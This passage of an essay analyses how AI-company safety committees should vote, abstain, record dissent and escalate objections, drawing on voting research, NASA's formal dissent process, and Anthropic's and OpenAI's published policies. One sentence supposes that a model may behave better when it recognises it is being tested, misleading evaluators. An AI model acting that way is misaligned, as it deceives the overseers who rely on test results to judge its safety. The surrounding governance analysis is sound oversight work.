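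A charter also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the natural quorum is the number of members who could form a majority. The Oversight Board requires a majority of its members and adjourns any meeting that falls short. For the committee of seven, a majority is four. Three dissenters could not block a meeting by staying away if the quorum were four, but they could if it were five. But a low quorum is dangerous if the charter counts only votes cast, because one person could approve the release when four members are present and three abstain.

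Notice periods similarly make it harder for a chair to quickly assemble four sympathetic members. The Oversight Board must give at least two days' notice of a remote meeting, except in an imminent emergency.

Counting gets harder when members have more than two choices, as on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Suppose three members find the safeguards sufficient, two find them insufficient and two want more evaluation. If the most popular option wins even without half the votes, the committee recommends release although four of its seven members wanted to hold the model. It can avoid this by voting first on whether to release the model now. If the answer is no, it can then vote on what the company should do next.

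### What happens when nothing passes

The chair could instead have put the question as a motion to hold the release. The two opponents of release would vote for the motion and the three supporters against, so it would fail under all three rules. If the charter counts votes cast, the outcome is the same with either motion, since release passes and holding fails. If it counts members present, both motions fail, because release has three votes of seven and holding has two. The committee has then decided nothing, and the default applies.

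Suppose two members of a seven-person committee abstain, and neither side has enough votes to carry a motion. The company cannot release the model if it needs the committee's approval, but it can if it may go ahead unless the committee objects. The abstentions therefore help whichever side wants the default outcome. A chair who understands this can get the result she wants by choosing the wording of the motion, so the charter should fix the wording in advance.

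Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority or quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. Inaction is cautious only if a release needs the committee's approval. If the committee has to act to stop a launch, a high threshold makes launching easier.

For a model that has crossed a danger threshold, delaying release is probably the better default, because a release is harder to reverse than a delay. With a mistaken delay, the company loses some revenue and its customers lose some weeks of use, but the committee can end the delay at its next meeting. An indecisive committee could still stall a good model indefinitely, so the charter should also set a date for a second vote or send the question to the board of directors. These rules do not bind a chief executive who can act without the committee, as OpenAI's can. An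 advisory committee that fails to reach a majority should therefore report the vote count and not present the default as its advice.

If one member of a seven-person committee withdraws, the other six can tie three to three. A charter could give the chair a second, casting vote to break the tie. But if all six are equally good judges, the chair's side is no more likely to be right than the other, so a coin toss would work as well, and letting the default outcome stand would be simpler than either. A chair who may decide for the whole group, as OpenAI's may, does not need a casting vote.

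### Reasons for abstaining

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a member might abstain because she feels inadequately informed, is uncertain, or mildly disapproves of a decision but doesn't want to oppose it actively. They add that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. In their scheme, a charter can permit abstention always, never or only for some decisions, but it is probably better to ask which reasons for abstaining the charter should accept.

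A member with a conflict of interest should not vote, but abstention is a poor remedy. An engineer who built the monitors and abstains on whether they work can still influence the discussion, and under a members-present rule her abstention has the effect of a no vote. Recusal solves both problems if the charter also leaves her out of the count of members present.

The Oversight Board requires members with a conflict to recuse themselves from a case immediately, and its staff keep a record of conflicts too slight for recusal. It counts current or former employment at Meta as a conflict. An internal committee could not copy that rule, because every member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to recuse themselves. It would need a narrower test, such as whether the member led the work under review or has a bonus that depends on the launch date. If the recused member is an engineer who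 worked on the monitors under review, the committee should question her before she leaves, since she may know more about them than anyone else.

How an unsure member should vote depends on the wording of the motion. If the motion is that the model is safe, a member who doesn't know whether it is can't honestly vote either way. But if the motion is that the company has shown its safeguards to be sufficient, a member who has read the report and is still unsure should vote no rather than abstain. OpenAI's framework is closer to the second wording, since it calls for the SAG to be confident in the safeguards.

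Members who abstain to avoid a quarrel mislead their colleagues by hiding mild disapproval that the committee needs to know about. The committee cannot verify members' motives, but its charter can require anyone who abstains to give a reason in writing. If a member abstains because she received the safeguards report the night before, the chair can postpone the vote. A member who only wants to avoid a quarrel would have to invent a reason, and might find it easier to vote.

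The Oversight Board goes further when it decides cases. All five members of a standard panel must take part and vote, "as abstentions are disallowed". If one of them cannot attend, the panel reschedules or someone else takes the seat. With five compulsory votes, a choice between two options cannot end in a tie. Schuett and colleagues described this ban on abstention in 2023, and it remains in the bylaws of June 2025. The board could not drop it alone, because any change to the rules on deciding cases also needs Meta's consent.

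The ban on abstaining suits those panels better than it would suit a safety committee. Panels deliberate in private, the board does not publish panelists' names, and its decisions include any dissenting views, so members risk little by voting. They also mostly judge single posts, which a layperson can read in a minute. The full membership reviews most draft decisions and can send a case to a new panel by majority vote if the first panel decides badly. A safety adviser, by contrast, votes in front of the people who appoint her, sometimes on a technical matter outside her field. If she cannot abstain, she may just follow someone else's vote.

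A less demanding arrangement is to seek consensus and vote only when that fails. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), the committee that chooses cases tries to reach consensus, but a simple majority is enough.

### Leaving the vote to better-informed colleagues

There is a respectable argument that members who know little should abstain even when they have an opinion. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) illustrates it with an example. Voters choose between the status quo and a new proposal, and all agree that the proposal is better if its cost is low and the status quo is better if the cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost. The others know only that there is a 90% chance that it is high.

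An uninformed voter does better to abstain when the other uninformed voters do, although she is 90% sure which side is right. The informed voters then decide, and her vote could only cancel that of a lone colleague who knows the answer. Supporting the status quo may seem the obvious choice, but if all the uninformed voters did so, one of their votes could change the result only if some other people had voted for the proposal. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost is low, so an uninformed vote would matter only when it was wrong. The uninformed voters cannot all support the proposal either, because each of them would then prefer to switch back.

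The argument requires that uninformed and informed voters want the same thing, and that a majority of the votes cast is enough to win, so that an abstention is neutral. A charter that requires a majority of the members present breaks the second condition. In the vote of three to two with two abstentions, the two who abstained may have meant to trust their colleagues, but under such a charter they blocked what most of those colleagues wanted.

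People seem to follow this logic, at least in a laboratory. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, put 56 Princeton students into groups of seven that had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student drew a ball and had a one in four chance of learning the answer for certain. All seven earned 80 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. When the two jars were equally likely, students who had learned nothing abstained 91% of the time.

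The researchers then had a computer add four votes for one of the jars in every round, whichever jar was correct. Uninformed students now abstained only 19% of the time and voted against the computer's jar 77% of the time. This was sensible because their votes cancelled some of the computer's votes and let the informed students decide. This result is the more relevant one for a safety committee. A member who knows that some colleagues will support any release has a reason to vote no even when she knows little about the model, although she would be wise to check that she has judged those colleagues correctly.

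In that experiment, informed voters knew the answer for certain, which nobody on a safety committee does. In *Let the Experts Decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2008) studied groups of three in which everyone could be wrong. In one version, the expert was right 83% of the time and the other two were each right 79% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than the expert alone. In another version, the expert was right 90% of the time and the others 65%. The majority is then right about 83% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone.

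The participants deferred too readily. The same researchers later reported that the less informed members abstained about half the time in the version with 83% and 79%, where everybody should have voted. Abstaining for lack of information is therefore reasonable only if the gap in knowledge is wide. Members of a safety committee seem likely to overestimate the gap, especially when the expert is senior or speaks confidently.

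The expert may also have an interest in the outcome. In Morton and Tyran's *Corruption in Committees* (2014), the less informed members knew there was some chance that the expert would vote for a favoured option regardless of the evidence. They abstained less, which improved the groups' decisions when the chance of bias was low. When the chance was high, the extra votes could not make up for the damage the biased experts did. The participants did not know which way a biased expert would lean. A safety committee usually has a better idea, because the head of a product team is more likely to want a launch than to oppose one.

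*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) warns that voters should delegate sparingly, even to experts they have correctly identified, because delegation reduces the variety of independent information. Committee members can also talk before they vote, which these voting models leave out. A member who doesn't understand the monitors can ask about them, and the chair should accept lack of information as a reason to abstain only after the member has had the chance to ask.

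### What it costs to copy the chair

Independent votes can make a committee much more accurate than any of its members. Suppose each of the seven members is right 70% of the time, and one member's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if at least four members are. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct votes are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so the majority is right 87.4% of the time. This is a case of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

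If three members always copy the chair, those four votes form a majority. The other three members can then never change the result, and the committee is right only as often as the chair, 70% of the time. Copying by fewer members also lowers the committee's accuracy, to 83.7% with one copier and 76.6% with two.

If two of the seven abstain and the remaining five vote independently, the committee is also right 83.7% of the time. One member who copies the chair thus reduces the committee's accuracy as much as two who abstain. Compulsory voting could make a committee less accurate if members who would have abstained copy the chair instead.

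A better-informed chair would deserve more deference. But if the other six members were still right 70% of the time, copying the chair would work better than voting independently only if the chair were right more than about 91% of the time.

The calculation also shows that a narrow majority is weak evidence. Each independent yes multiplies the odds in favour of release by 7/3, the ratio of 70% to 30%, and each no divides them by the same amount. If the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe before the vote, a four-to-three vote leaves a 70% chance that release is right, the same as a single member's yes, because the other six votes cancel. A vote of five to two gives 93%, and a unanimous vote 99.7%. A chief executive who hears only that the committee approved the release cannot tell which of these votes took place.

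In the original example, the chair was one of the four who accepted the safeguards report. If the other three who accepted it had merely copied the chair, the four-to-three vote would amount to one opinion against three, and the chance that release is right would be about 16%. The chief executive could not tell this from the count without also knowing how the members reached their votes.

These figures depend on the generous assumptions that the question has a right answer, that members vote honestly, and that they are right more often than not. If each of the seven members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 29% of the time, so the vote is less reliable than one member's judgement. Members could be wrong this often if a new type of attack fools most specialists in the same way.

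Independence is the least realistic assumption, because all seven members read the same test results. Suppose the results are sound 80% of the time, and members are then right 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the results are misleading, perhaps because the model behaved better when it recognised a test, and members are right only 30% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority's accuracy falls from 87.4% with independent votes to 79.9%. Adding members barely helps, since even a committee of thousands would be right only about 80% of the time. A second source of evidence, such as tests by an outside laboratory, would improve accuracy more here than extra members would.

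Members can also give shared evidence too much weight. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports this effect in groups of seven and fifteen. Each participant received a private clue and saw the same expert opinion as everyone else. The expert was more reliable than any one clue but less reliable than all the clues together. Participants followed the expert far more often than they should have, and the majority usually agreed with the expert. Groups of fifteen made significantly worse decisions than similar groups that had not seen the opinion.

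For groups of seven, the difference was not significant, partly because some people in the groups without an expert voted against their own clues, which lowered the baseline. So the experiment is only weak evidence about a committee of the size in the example. More worryingly, its questionnaire showed that more than half of the participants severely underestimated how much a group gains by pooling its members' information. The minority who understood this could do little because the others outvoted them.

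The participants followed the shared information less when the researchers presented it as background odds, which made it less prominent on the screen during voting. A committee might benefit similarly if members wrote down their votes and reasons before hearing the chair's recommendation. Members would still know the test results, but the chair's opinion would not influence the first count. This suggestion is an inference, because the experiment did not test the procedure and its participants could not talk to one another.

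A committee could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, though it does not need one if several members already sincerely object. An assigned objection adds no evidence by itself, because the member would have raised it whatever the tests had found. It may still help if preparing it reveals something the others missed, or if hearing it makes someone with real doubts more willing to speak.

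### Larger majorities and vetoes

The calculations so far give both kinds of mistake equal weight, but releasing an unsafe model is usually worse than holding back a safe one. A charter can account for this by requiring more than a simple majority to approve a release. If each member again judges independently and is right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or not, the rules compare as follows.

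| What a release needs | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 votes | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 4 of 7 votes, including one member with a veto | 7.7% | 34.9% |
| 5 of 7 votes | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 6 of 7 votes | 0.4% | 67.1% |
| All 7 votes | 0.02% | 91.8% |

Requiring five votes instead of four to approve a model cuts approvals of unsafe models by more than three quarters, but it also holds back about a third of safe models. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm an unsafe model could do and how quickly the committee can review a held model again. Requiring unanimity, which amounts to giving every member a veto, holds back nearly every model.

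In this comparison, giving one member a veto holds back about as many safe models as the five-vote rule but lets through more than twice as many unsafe ones, because so much depends on one person's judgement. A veto is therefore justified only if its holder knows more than the other members or is harder to pressure. A head of security with a fixed term might qualify, but a member whom the chief executive can replace next year probably would not.

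The table's figures also depend on members voting the same way under every rule. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite earlier theoretical work in which Condorcet's result still holds when members vote strategically under simple majority or supermajority rules, but not under unanimity. When a release needs all seven votes, a doubter's vote matters only if the other six have voted yes. She may reason that six colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and vote yes against her own judgement. If several members do this, a unanimous vote may hide several doubts, and the real rate of dangerous mistakes would be higher than 0.02%.

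## Recording a dissent and sending it to those who decide

A chief executive can learn from a vote count how many members object to a release, but not why. The count can sometimes mislead even when everyone has voted honestly, which is easiest to see in a smaller committee.

Anna, Ben and Carla have to advise on a new model. They agree that a release requires both reliable tests and adequate safeguards. Anna thinks the company has both. Ben trusts the tests but not the safeguards, and Carla trusts the safeguards but not the tests.

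| | Are the tests reliable? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The members vote two to one that each condition is met, but two to one against release, even though none of them has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise whenever a group has to judge several conditions and a conclusion that depends on all of them.

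The chair can get either answer by choosing what to put to the vote. The committee approves the model if she asks about the two conditions and treats release as following from them, but not if she asks only about release. She could also truthfully report that the committee found the tests reliable and the safeguards adequate, which the chief executive would naturally read as advice to release.

The gap widens as the number of conditions grows. With three conditions, Anna, Ben and Carla could each reject a different one, so that every condition passes two to one while all three oppose release. With seven members and seven conditions, every condition could pass six to one while all seven members oppose release. A safety case usually rests on many claims, so a committee that approves it claim by claim could endorse a release that none of its members wants.

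This problem can arise under OpenAI's procedure because its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses a model's capabilities before its safeguards. Suppose Carla loses the argument about the tests. When the group turns to the safeguards, she must either keep doubting the tests or accept her colleagues' finding and judge the safeguards on that basis. If she accepts it, she votes yes, and the group recommends release even though two of its three members think the model should not be released. OpenAI's published framework does not cover this case.

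Neither method is clearly better. Suppose that each of seven members judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, that their judgements are independent, and that members support release only if they think both conditions are met. If the committee votes on the conditions separately, it approves about 11% of the models that fail one condition and holds back about 24% of those that meet both. If it votes only on release, it approves about 4% of the models that fail one condition but holds back about 52% of those that meet both. The single vote is more cautious but delays many more good models. A committee should choose between the methods before it knows how its members will vote.

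The majority's reasons matter as well. In the committee of seven, four members accepted the report on the safeguards, which include trained refusals and monitors. Two of the four might think that the refusals work and the monitors are poor, while the other two think the opposite. If the three doubters trust neither, then five of the seven distrust the refusals and five distrust the monitors, yet the committee still votes four to three for release. Each of the four is being consistent, since one working safeguard may be enough. But the chief executive ought to know that neither safeguard has the confidence of most members.

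A committee can avoid most of this confusion by recording each member's answer on each condition next to her vote. The record also shows what would change the result. In the committee of three, stronger safeguards would change Ben's vote and longer tests would change Carla's, and either would produce a majority for release. An executive who knew only that release had lost two to one might order both, or give up on a model that needed one more week of testing.

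### From an objection to an answer

The committee needs a procedure for written dissent because a record of answers doesn't explain anyone's reasons or require a response to them.

The dissenting member should begin by stating her objection and what would answer it. "I am not comfortable with the monitors" gives her colleagues nothing to check. One of the three doubters could instead write that nobody has measured how often the monitors miss an attack, and that she would support release if an outside team tried 60 new attacks and the monitors caught them all. Monitors that miss one attack in 20 would pass that test less than 5% of the time. Her colleagues could then run the test, argue that it is too strict, or explain why the miss rate doesn't matter.

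Naming a test also commits her to changing her vote if the monitors pass. But a member may have a good objection that no test result would change, such as the belief that no company should release a model with these capabilities, however good the monitors are. She should then say that she disputes the standard and not the evidence, because more testing won't settle the matter and the directors may have to.

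She should write her objection before the vote if she can, while it might still persuade someone. It then goes into the file in her own words, attached to the committee's recommendation. A chair's summary such as "some members raised questions about monitoring" would leave out the missing measurement and the test. The three doubters could write a joint minority report, but these tend to keep only what every signatory accepts, so any of them with an unusual reason should add a page of her own.

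The committee then replies in writing. The four in the majority must say whether they think the monitors rarely miss an attack, or think misses are tolerable because the refusals stop most attacks first. If they are split on this, as in the example above, they will discover it when they draft the reply. This may be a better reason to require a reply than courtesy to the minority.

Both documents go to a named person who can change the decision, because sending them to someone who can only acknowledge them isn't escalation. At OpenAI, the first recipient would be the chief executive or a delegate. If that person has already ruled against the minority, or set the launch date the minority objects to, the documents need to go to the board. In either case, the recipient should give reasons in a signed answer.

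The procedure also needs a deadline for the recipient to respond and a rule on whether the release waits until then. If the recipient has five working days but the company may release the model on the second, the dissenters will be arguing about a model that customers already use. So the release should normally wait.

The recipient of a dissent may not answer by the deadline. If the release then goes ahead by default, the recipient can defeat any dissent by leaving it unread. But if the hold continues until someone answers, one executive on holiday can block the release. It would be better to pass the papers to the next person up and extend the hold by a few days.

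OpenAI does not let its safety advisers block a decision by prolonging the debate. A hold of this kind is compatible with that rule because the chief executive could end it at any moment by signing a decision. His only new obligation would be to answer the objection before releasing the model.

Some changes can't wait five days, such as a repair to a safeguard that attackers have already beaten. OpenAI has a fast track for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, in which the SAG processes a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. A dissent procedure would need a similar exception, limited to steps that reduce risk, because otherwise a company could describe every launch as urgent.

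### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA has a more developed procedure for dissent than any AI developer has published. It lost two space shuttles and their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. NASA acknowledges in a training presentation, *Dissenting Opinions*, that before some of its mishaps and tragedies, people inside and outside the agency held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard.

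The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority. NASA responded with technical authorities, officials who oversee programmes independently. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three kinds, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. An engineer who thinks a project manager is taking too great a risk can turn to these specialists, who check the project but aren't responsible for delivering it.

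Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a team member assessing a decision can agree with it, disagree but be willing to support it fully, or disagree and submit a dissenting opinion. She should normally raise her concern and its basis while the team is still deliberating. If she disagrees with the outcome and thinks the issue is important enough for the next level of management to review, she can ask for her dissent to be recorded and resolved.

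The dissenter herself judges whether a dispute is important enough to send upwards. If managers made that judgement, they could dismiss disputes over their own decisions as too minor. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides for staff, adds that every team member has a fundamental responsibility to express her views to the appropriate leader. An engineer who keeps a serious doubt to herself has therefore failed at part of her job, which makes speaking up look less like disloyalty.

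The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) studies how NASA makes rules against contaminating other worlds. An appendix defines a dissenting opinion at NASA as a view that a decision needs to change for the good of the agency, together with a request for higher-level review, so a note in the minutes would not be enough.

NASA changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent" in August 2020 and revised the process at the same time, according to the change history in its governance policy (NASA, 2023). *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (NASA, 2023), a seminar for engineers at the Goddard Space Flight Center, explained that the process is for substantive disagreements with decisions that may have negative consequences. A flowchart in the slides sends a safety issue to safety specialists first and ends the process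 if the two sides settle their conflict. So a formal dissent need not go to the top of the agency, and often it may only bring in a specialist who can settle the point.

The middle choice, to disagree but support the decision, is useful because it keeps small disagreements out of the formal process. A safety committee could adopt it with two changes. First, the committee should record who takes the middle choice. NASA's wording ties the record to a request for a formal dissent, so these members' disagreement may go unrecorded. A chief executive deciding on a release needs to know about it, because a committee with one formal dissenter and three reluctant supporters is much less sure than a committee with one dissenter and six enthusiasts. Second, the committee should define "fully support" as doing the work the decision requires, not vouching for the decision.

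An unofficial copy of a NASA memorandum describes two further rules. Each formal dissent goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision, and each NASA centre keeps a list of its dissents that shows their status and how far up they have gone. The copy is weak evidence of what NASA does today, but both ideas are sensible. A manager's immediate superior has often approved the plan in dispute, so a second level makes it more likely that the dissent reaches someone who has not. Anyone who inspects the list can see which dissents are still unanswered.

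NASA is an imperfect comparison for AI developers. It is a large public agency with many layers of management and specialists in several chains of authority, whereas at OpenAI the board is only two levels above the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG members who advise it, so they have less independence than a technical authority is supposed to have.

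NASA's procedure also works less well when the disputed decision comes from the top. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees addressed a formal dissent to the agency's interim administrator, Sean Duffy. The aviation magazine Flying reported that they were protesting against "rapid and wasteful changes" dictated by the White House. Duffy headed the agency, so nobody above him at NASA could review the dissent, and he answered to the White House, whose policy they opposed. Safety advisers who object to a chief executive's own plan are in a similar position unless they can reach the directors.

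### Internal feedback at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closer to a dissent procedure than OpenAI's rules do. Anthropic asks for comprehensive internal feedback on each draft risk report, particularly on weaknesses in method, gaps in the analysis, and places that need more evidence. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether to approve the report. They must then promptly send the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

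This arrangement has two strengths. Decision-makers see the objections before they decide, and directors and trustees who did not write the report see them later. An executive who knows the board will read a critic's comments has a reason to take them seriously. The table below compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules with the procedure described above.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
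| A critic puts an objection in writing | Anthropic invites internal feedback on the risk report | No rule for outvoted members |
| The objection travels with the recommendation | Yes, the feedback accompanies the report | OpenAI documents the SAG's "decision and reasoning" |
| Someone replies in writing | No rule | No rule |
| A person who can change the decision receives it | The two officers before approval, the board and LTBT afterwards | Leadership receives the recommendation and its rationale |
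| The release waits for an answer | No rule | No rule |

Anthropic does not state whether it passes on the feedback word for word or in summary, or whether it includes the writers' names. It may also use the feedback to improve the report, which is sensible, but a reader of the final version might not learn that a critic had found the first version badly wrong. Anthropic revised its rule on the use of internal feedback in April 2026 and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

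Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it also publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but its feedback procedure refers only to risk reports. An engineer who objects to a release between reports may therefore have no guaranteed route to the board. Even if she objects to a risk report, the directors ordinarily receive her objection after the two officers have approved the report, and the policy does not require a release to wait until the directors have read the objection.

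Critics also need to see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explains that some information is material to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, and 200 readers are far more than would sit on any safety committee. But an employee outside that group may lack the information she needs to support her suspicion.

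There is no guarantee that the public will hear about internal dissent. Anthropic's list of what a published risk report must contain includes its evidence, its reasoning and its view of whether the benefits justify the risks, but not disagreement among its own staff. Anthropic does ask outside reviewers to address whether and why they disagree with the report's key claims, in a written review that it wants made public. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Such a review is required only in limited cases, such as when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and the Trust may ask for a private review.

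OpenAI makes a similar distinction. If the SAG asks for an independent expert's opinion, that opinion becomes part of the analysis the group considers, but an outvoted member's opinion has no such guarantee. Both companies give an outsider's disagreement a clearer place than an insider's, although the insider has probably spent more time with the model. The likely reason is that outsiders are more credible because the company does not employ them. But there is also reason to believe a member who criticises her employer's product, because she has something to lose.

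Anthropic's channel for reporting violations and OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy are both poorly suited to disagreements about judgement. *Stifling Dissent*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, identifies the same gap in federal agencies. Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and broken rules, and can comment on policy only in limited ways. POGO therefore argues for an official way to raise policy concerns that also protects the people who raise them.

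### Getting a dissent to OpenAI's board

OpenAI could fill much of its gap by adding one sentence to its promise to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, stating that any member's dissent goes to leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with the recommendation. It has had an opportunity to do so, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. Korbak, Wang and Balesni called well-defined internal procedures part of "an essential safety mechanism" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they sent to the SAG and SSC in October after the company dismissed them.

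The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of AI developers, goes further and recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG. This would give an advisory committee the power to decide. But if leadership still appointed the members and the chair, it could choose people likely to agree with it, and the three doubters would still lose whenever the chair sided with the four. At least while leadership makes those appointments, the doubters would gain more from a rule that sends their reasons to the directors.

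Some evidence suggests that the directors would use the information. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked about information or requested more data before its final review. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony as limited evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is trying to carry out its oversight role.

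Kolter's account suggests a more active committee than one would expect from the framework, which gives the full board the power to reverse a decision. It doesn't show whether a doubt inside the SAG prompted either request. If one did, somebody found an informal way to tell the directors, and a formal route would ensure that the next doubter could tell them without knowing the right person.

### Delay, defensive paperwork and dissents that go unanswered

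A single hold of five working days is short compared with the months it took to build a model, although executives will object that written dissent slows the company down. OpenAI already accepts a larger burden for safety, since Constantin estimates the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A four-to-three vote is also weak evidence that a release is safe, and a week seems a short time to check it.

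Seven members who can each hold a release for five working days could delay it for seven weeks if they filed their objections one after another. The committee can prevent this by setting one date for all objections and allowing one hold for each release, with a second only if someone produces new evidence. A determined opponent can still usually find something she considers new, so the person who receives the dissent should decide whether it qualifies.

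Members may also file dissents to protect themselves in case a release goes badly and somebody asks who approved it, which makes a dissent less informative. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that a release is unsafe. One member objects to 90% of unsafe releases but also to 80% of safe ones, so her dissent should raise his estimate only to about 33%. Another member objects to only 60% of unsafe releases but to just 10% of safe ones, so her dissent should raise it to about 72%.

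Requiring dissenters to state what would answer their objection should discourage some of this, because naming a test that the company may soon run is riskier than writing that one has concerns. NASA's middle choice also helps, because a member with a slight doubt can have it noted without starting an appeal. In practice, companies may have the opposite problem of too few written objections. If their lawyers worry that a written warning could later appear in court, they may encourage people to raise doubts only in conversation, and the chief executive will then depend on the chair's memory of what was said.

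The most serious risk is that the company files every dissent correctly and ignores it. An executive can sign a two-line answer, release the model, and later cite the procedure as proof that he listened. The dissenters may then be worse off than if there were no procedure, because they have used up their formal objection and the company looks more careful than it was. No rule can force the executive to consider a dissent, and requiring a reply only makes it harder for him to claim later that he did not know about it.

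A committee can reduce this danger by reviewing old dissents once evidence comes in. Suppose the doubter wrote that the monitors probably miss more than one attack in 20, and after six months of use they appear to miss one in 12. The company then knows it has to repair the monitors and give her next warning more weight. If they miss only one in 500, she should be less confident next time, and the four who voted for release deserve the credit. These reviews would take little work, because the objection already contains the prediction to check. The directors should carry them out, since the executive who overruled her would otherwise be assessing his own decision.

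## Dissenting in public while staying on the committee

If a company files a member's dissent and ignores it, she can stay on the committee and still let people outside the company know that she disagrees. They may learn only that the vote was close, or they may learn who objected and why, and her risk usually grows with how much they learn.

### From a published count to an interview

Suppose again that the committee of seven votes four to three to release a model that can break into software. The company could publish the count, with or without names. It could also publish the minority's reasons, signed or unsigned. Or one of the three dissenters could talk to a journalist, whether or not the company approves.

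| Form | What outsiders learn | What the member risks |
|---|---|---|
| Published tally | How close the vote was | Little, unless people guess who she is |
| Named votes | Who objected, and over time who always follows the chair | Pressure from customers, investors and future employers |
| Anonymous minority opinion | Why the minority objected | Colleagues may recognise her argument |
| Signed opinion | The reasons, and whose expertise supports them | Her reputation if she is wrong, and her employer's resentment |
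| Statement to the press | Whatever she tells the reporter and the reporter uses | Her seat, and a possible breach of confidentiality |

Publishing a vote tally burdens the members least, and a hospital can still learn from it whether the committee was unanimous or split four to three. A four-to-three split would be much weaker evidence that the release is right than a unanimous vote.

Names help outsiders weigh the objection. A doubt about the monitors deserves more attention if the head of security is one of the three. Over many votes, names also show which members always side with the chair, and therefore how many independent opinions a majority contains.

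The executives who reappoint the members will probably know how each of them voted, so publishing a dissent without names protects the dissenter from customers and strangers online, but hardly at all from her employer. Publication can also make things worse for her at work, because a dissent that customers can read embarrasses the company more than one kept on file.

A vote without an explanation also leaves readers to guess the reason. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes this problem at the US Federal Reserve, where people like to sort policymakers into inflation "hawks" and more lenient "doves". A policymaker who seems relaxed about inflation may simply believe that reducing it would put more people out of work than her colleagues expect. A safety adviser who votes no could similarly get a reputation for timidity when she only believes that the monitors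 fail more often than her colleagues estimate. In a written opinion, she can explain this and name the test that would change her mind.

A committee member who talks to a journalist can do so before a release, when it might still affect the decision. But her colleagues may have no chance to reply, and readers can't check her account against the committee's records. She is also more likely to lose her seat. Even a published paper can cause trouble, as Helen Toner's paper criticizing OpenAI did before the board conflict of 2023.

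### Central banks and Meta's Oversight Board

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has named its dissenters in the statement announcing each decision since March 2002. Before that, it published the votes several weeks later, after the next meeting. The Bank of England also publishes how each member voted, while the European Central Bank does not.

The three banks have differed just as much in what they publish about their discussions. As of 2014, the Federal Reserve released both minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England only minutes, and the ECB neither (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). The Bank of England has since begun to publish part of its transcripts, and the ECB has committed to more detailed accounts of its meetings, though not to full transcripts.

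The ECB's reluctance to publish votes makes more sense given that most members of its governing council run a national central bank. Published votes would show each country's politicians whether their own governor had backed the interest rate they wanted. A safety committee whose members come from different teams has a milder version of this problem, because a product team could see that its own colleague had voted to delay its launch.

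Named votes still leave out most of the disagreement. Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) uses transcripts from Greenspan's time as chair to compare what members said with how they voted. Members dissented in 7.5% of official votes, but the rate of disagreement over the short-term interest rate was roughly 30% in discussion. Because members customarily dissent only over fundamental disagreements, a published unanimous vote is weak evidence that nobody objected, unless the committee also publishes some of its reasoning.

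Meta's Oversight Board publishes dissenting views without the panellists' names. The board had 22 members when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, so a reader who found a single dissent and knew nothing else would have had a one in 22 chance of guessing its author. In the committee of seven, three members dissented, so a guess that a particular member was among them would be right three times in seven. If people know that the chair voted for release, the chance that each of the others dissented rises to one in two.

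The board circulates its minutes to members within a week and doesn't publish them, although it has sometimes let reporters sit in on meetings. Its subject is also easier to discuss in public than a safety committee's. Dissenting panellists can usually talk openly about the disputed post, whereas the three doubters' evidence is a confidential test report.

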